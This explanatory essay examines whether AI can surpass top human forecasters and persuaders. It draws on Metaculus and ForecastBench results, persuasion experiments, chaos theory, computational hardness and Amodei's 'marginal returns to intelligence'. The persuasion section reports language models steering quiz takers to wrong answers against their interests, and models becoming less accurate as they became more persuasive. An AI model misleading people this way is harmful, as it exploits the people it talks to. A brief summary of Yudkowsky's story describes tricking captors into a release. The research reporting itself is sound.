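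But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, about different events, and the institute accepts that its adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

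In a better test, people and machines answer the same questions in the same months. The forecasting site Metaculus runs such a test with a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, whose makers compete for prizes. Typical questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. The table shows the bot team's average score per question, where zero means the teams did equally well.

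| Tournament | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it, and −0.26 means about 99.7%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so two equally good teams would usually differ by more than this by chance.

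The professionals still did better as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, people took the top two places in spring and a bot came third. A bot was leading the summer cup in late August.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains why he changed his mind about AI forecasters. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He now works with Preseen, a company that makes an AI forecasting system, and thinks he used to overrate hard-to-quantify judgement, which people rely on partly because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, and Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question.

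AI has matched trained people at forecasting, but there is no good evidence yet that it has passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, though the bots were still far behind in mid-2025 and the gap had almost closed a year later. The change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. It could be the start of a plateau or an ordinary pause in improvement.

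De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allowed people "simple automated tools", but a language model that reads hundreds of web pages is hardly simple. If people keep up with AI only by using AI, the prediction will not really have come true.

An AI can also make a lot of money from forecasting without being more accurate than the best people. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. A skilled person can find mispriced bets too, but an AI can look through hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest.

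### What a tie in forecasting can tell us

Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a true probability p, and a forecaster says q. The expected squared error is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected error of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. On ForecastBench's scale, they would score 54.2 and 53.1, a difference of about one point, although a ten-percentage-point mistake about an election would matter a lot to a campaign or an investor. Nearly equal scores can therefore hide a real difference in skill, as draws can in chess.

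Market prices give another hint of how much room there is to forecast better. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the price from when the organisers compiled the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than they would have by repeating that price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, came closest.

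ForecastBench's own basic language models scored 51.5 on these questions, barely above guessing, when they weren't given the price, and 68.1 when they were. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so much of the models' apparent forecasting ability was information from other people.

Market prices may seem close to a ceiling on forecasting accuracy partly because half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little for a better forecaster to correct. The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Dominus compared the price shown to forecasters with the price ten days later, and found that the average squared error fell by 9%, from 0.0843 to 0.0767. It fell because traders had learned more, and a forecaster who found the same facts earlier would have had the lower error earlier.

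The standard questions also cover only part of forecasting. A government, for example, wants to know what will happen *if* it adopts a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that tests about a year ago found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions, and that experts think they still trail the best superforecasters on them. Human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in September. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, but Alexander describes errors in the same direction every year.

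### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor, although few experiments test their prediction. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans hold short online debates with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, its lead over people was not statistically significant.

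The results in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) were closer to the prediction. The 1,242 participants included people who took a quiz for money while either a person or an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in a chat window for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Human persuaders could win a bonus for success. The quiz takers went along with the human persuaders 60% of the time and with the AI 68% of the time. When persuaders argued for wrong answers, the AI lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and humans by about 8.

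The quiz takers lost money when they followed bad advice, so in a small way the AI did persuade people against their own interests better than humans did. But the human persuaders were ordinary online participants, not trained salespeople or con artists. The quiz takers also had little reason to resist, and losing a few cents on a trivia question is very different from handing over one's savings.

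*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing added only about 1.6 points to the average change of opinion on a 100-point scale. Training specifically for persuasion helped more, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved people by about 16 points, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, which became less accurate as the models became more persuasive.

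Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between people and language models (0.02 standard deviations). Several of those studies used single written messages. The newer studies of conversations are a better guide, because a model that can answer objections has more ways to use its knowledge. Even so, the models that beat people did so by a modest margin. The prediction already looks doubtful for ordinary people and remains largely untested for skilled persuaders with high stakes.

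A larger and much more capable model changed few additional minds, which fits the idea that persuasion has a ceiling. But nobody has compared the 16 points with what a team of professionals could achieve in the same ten-minute chat, so we can't tell how close either is to that ceiling. An AI could also do damage without being unusually persuasive, because it can talk to millions of people at once.

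### Chaos

In some systems, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. Scientists call such systems chaotic, and the weather is the usual example. If errors in a forecast double every day and a half, then

error after t days = error today × 2^(t/1.5)

Errors in a weather forecast double about every 1.5 days, so forecasting one day further ahead with the same accuracy requires measuring today's weather about 1.6 times more precisely. Ten extra days require measurements about 100 times more precise, and thirty extra days require them to be about a million times more precise. A more intelligent forecaster gains a little from each improvement but soon needs more precise instruments than anyone can build. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a similar rate in detailed weather models, where cutting the initial error to a tenth extended the forecast by up to five days.

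Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argues that chaos would prevent a superintelligence from predicting some things, however well it thought. This limit comes from the system being predicted, so it applies to any mind that relies on measurements of finite precision. It still leaves some long-range predictions possible. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict the temperature there on a particular day next July.

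A mind that can act on events may not need to predict them far ahead. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will lean in ten seconds, but keeps it upright by making small corrections. An AI could likewise manage a factory or an election campaign by watching what happens and adjusting.

It also isn't always clear where the limit lies. Meteorologists long held that daily weather could be usefully forecast only about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, and got skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. They chose the adjustments using records of the weather that followed, so nobody could have issued those forecasts at the time. Some of the adjustments also compensated for faults in GraphCast. The result suggests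 that the two-week figure partly reflected the limits of existing models and measurements, although chaos still limits forecasting.

It is much harder to say how far human affairs are chaotic. Few elections are as close as the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes out of nearly six million in Florida. A rainstorm in the right county might have changed the result, so no one could have been sure of it a month before.

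### Missing data and the falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a very intelligent mind can manage with very little data. In it, a human race of Einsteins receives a series of pictures from another universe. The senders think far more slowly than the humans, who have decades to study each picture. The humans work out the senders' physics from a handful of pictures and eventually trick the senders into building a machine that lets the humans out.

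Yudkowsky goes further, claiming that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame. He argues that each bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining theories and that a video frame contains millions of bits, so three frames could in principle rule out an enormous number. In his view, human scientists use very little of the information in their data.

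titotal examined this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) and concluded that it could not. The frames fit much simpler theories, such as one in which everything accelerates towards the bottom of the picture. A reasoner who prefers simple explanations should favor those until something rules them out.

Some arithmetic supports titotal. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls 5.4 millimetres by the second and another 16.3 by the third. Subtracting one distance from the other gives the acceleration, 10.9 millimetres per frame per frame. In Newton's theory gravity weakens with height, but over one metre this would change the acceleration figure by only about three millionths of a millimetre. Einstein's correction to Newton would change it by less than the width of an atom. A pixel might cover a millimetre, so both effects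 would be far too small to see. The frames contain millions of bits, but hardly any of them help to show which theory of gravity is true.

Yudkowsky could reply that he said only that the reasoner would *consider* general relativity, not believe it. This weaker claim is harder to refute, since an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would consider every theory. However, a theory is of no use until there is some reason to prefer it to the others. Einstein needed few new measurements, but he already had Newton's laws, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and two centuries of careful astronomy.

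Today's language models have read the physics textbooks, so like Einstein they start from existing physics rather than from webcam images alone. They more often lack particular facts, such as what a rival company decided this morning or how a new drug affects the liver. Better reasoning can sometimes recover such facts from indirect evidence, but not when there is no such evidence.

### Problems that take too long to compute

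Sometimes all the information is available but finding the answer would take too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from. A computer that checks a billion routes a second would need nearly two years to check them all, and about ten million years if there were 25 cities. Some methods are faster than checking every route, but computer scientists widely believe that no method is fast on every possible map, and a superintelligence would face the same difficulty.

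The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that such results rule out little in practice. They usually concern the worst case, the map that is hardest to solve, while real maps have patterns that a method can exploit. In 2006 a team of mathematicians proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Ordinary programs quickly find routes within a few per cent of the shortest, which is usually close enough for a delivery company.

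The mathematical limits on computation also apply to human brains, and people still find workable answers, so a machine only needs to find better approximate answers to outperform them. Chess on ever larger boards is provably intractable, but engines still beat grandmasters on the standard board. A machine can also solve a different problem instead, as when a company opens another warehouse because a delivery route is too hard to plan.

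Hardness does matter where people have designed a problem to be hard in nearly every case. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for even a very intelligent attacker to try them all. The attacker has to find a flaw in the encryption method or get the key from someone who has it, and greater intelligence could help with both. Hardness results rule out a machine that plans everything perfectly, but we can't infer from them how much better than people an imperfect planner could be.

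### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests a more practical way to think about these limits. He asks how much more progress extra intelligence would bring, much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker or field. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory with plenty of ideas but too few microscopes may likewise gain little from extra intelligence.

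Amodei lists several things that can hold intelligence back: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, chaos, the laws of physics, and human rules and habits. For example, cells divide at their own pace, and researchers testing a drug against ageing have to wait for their patients to grow old. He still thinks that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because over time intelligence can be used to get around many of these obstacles.

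Greater intelligence could speed up drug development only modestly and still greatly increase the number of drugs that succeed. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. Designing it instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, which less than doubles the speed. But only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If better design raised that to five in ten, the same amount of testing would yield five times as many approved drugs.

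More effective drugs can also be tested on fewer patients. The number a trial needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. A more intelligent researcher would gain little from thinking faster and much more from making better choices about what to test.

As AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck should move to later ones, such as testing and checking. If ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them, another average idea becomes less valuable, and a good way to choose which ideas to test next becomes more valuable. AI has so far done poorly at this kind of judgement.

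### Mistaking the human limit for the limit of the task

People have often assumed that the best human performance is the best possible. Go players had refined their game for more than two thousand years when an improved version of AlphaGo beat dozens of professionals online around New Year 2017. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, concluded that no human had come near the truth of the game. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion will probably prove false.

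Experts' forecasts of political events have been far less accurate than forecasts can be. Tetlock's 2005 findings showed that people who had studied politics all their lives did little better than chance, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that political events were close to unpredictable. The superforecasters, with ordinary human brains, later did much better.

This history is a weaker argument than it looks, because people remember the limits that were overcome. Inventors have been trying to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, and cleverer inventors have got no closer. The two kinds of case usually differ in the reason for believing in the limit. Physicists can derive the impossibility of perpetual motion from laws that they have tested in other ways, and anyone can check every position in noughts and crosses. Before 2016, the only evidence of a limit in Go was that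 no one had played better.

The supposed ceiling on political forecasting is closer to the Go case. Chance certainly plays some part in politics, but nobody has calculated how much. The claim that people are near the limit rests mainly on nobody having done much better yet.

Researchers may soon be able to measure such a ceiling directly in a simpler world. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. A researcher can load a saved game, replay it a thousand times and count how often each side wins, which is impossible with real history. If one side wins 700 times, its true probability of winning is about 70%, and the researcher can measure how far each forecast was from it.
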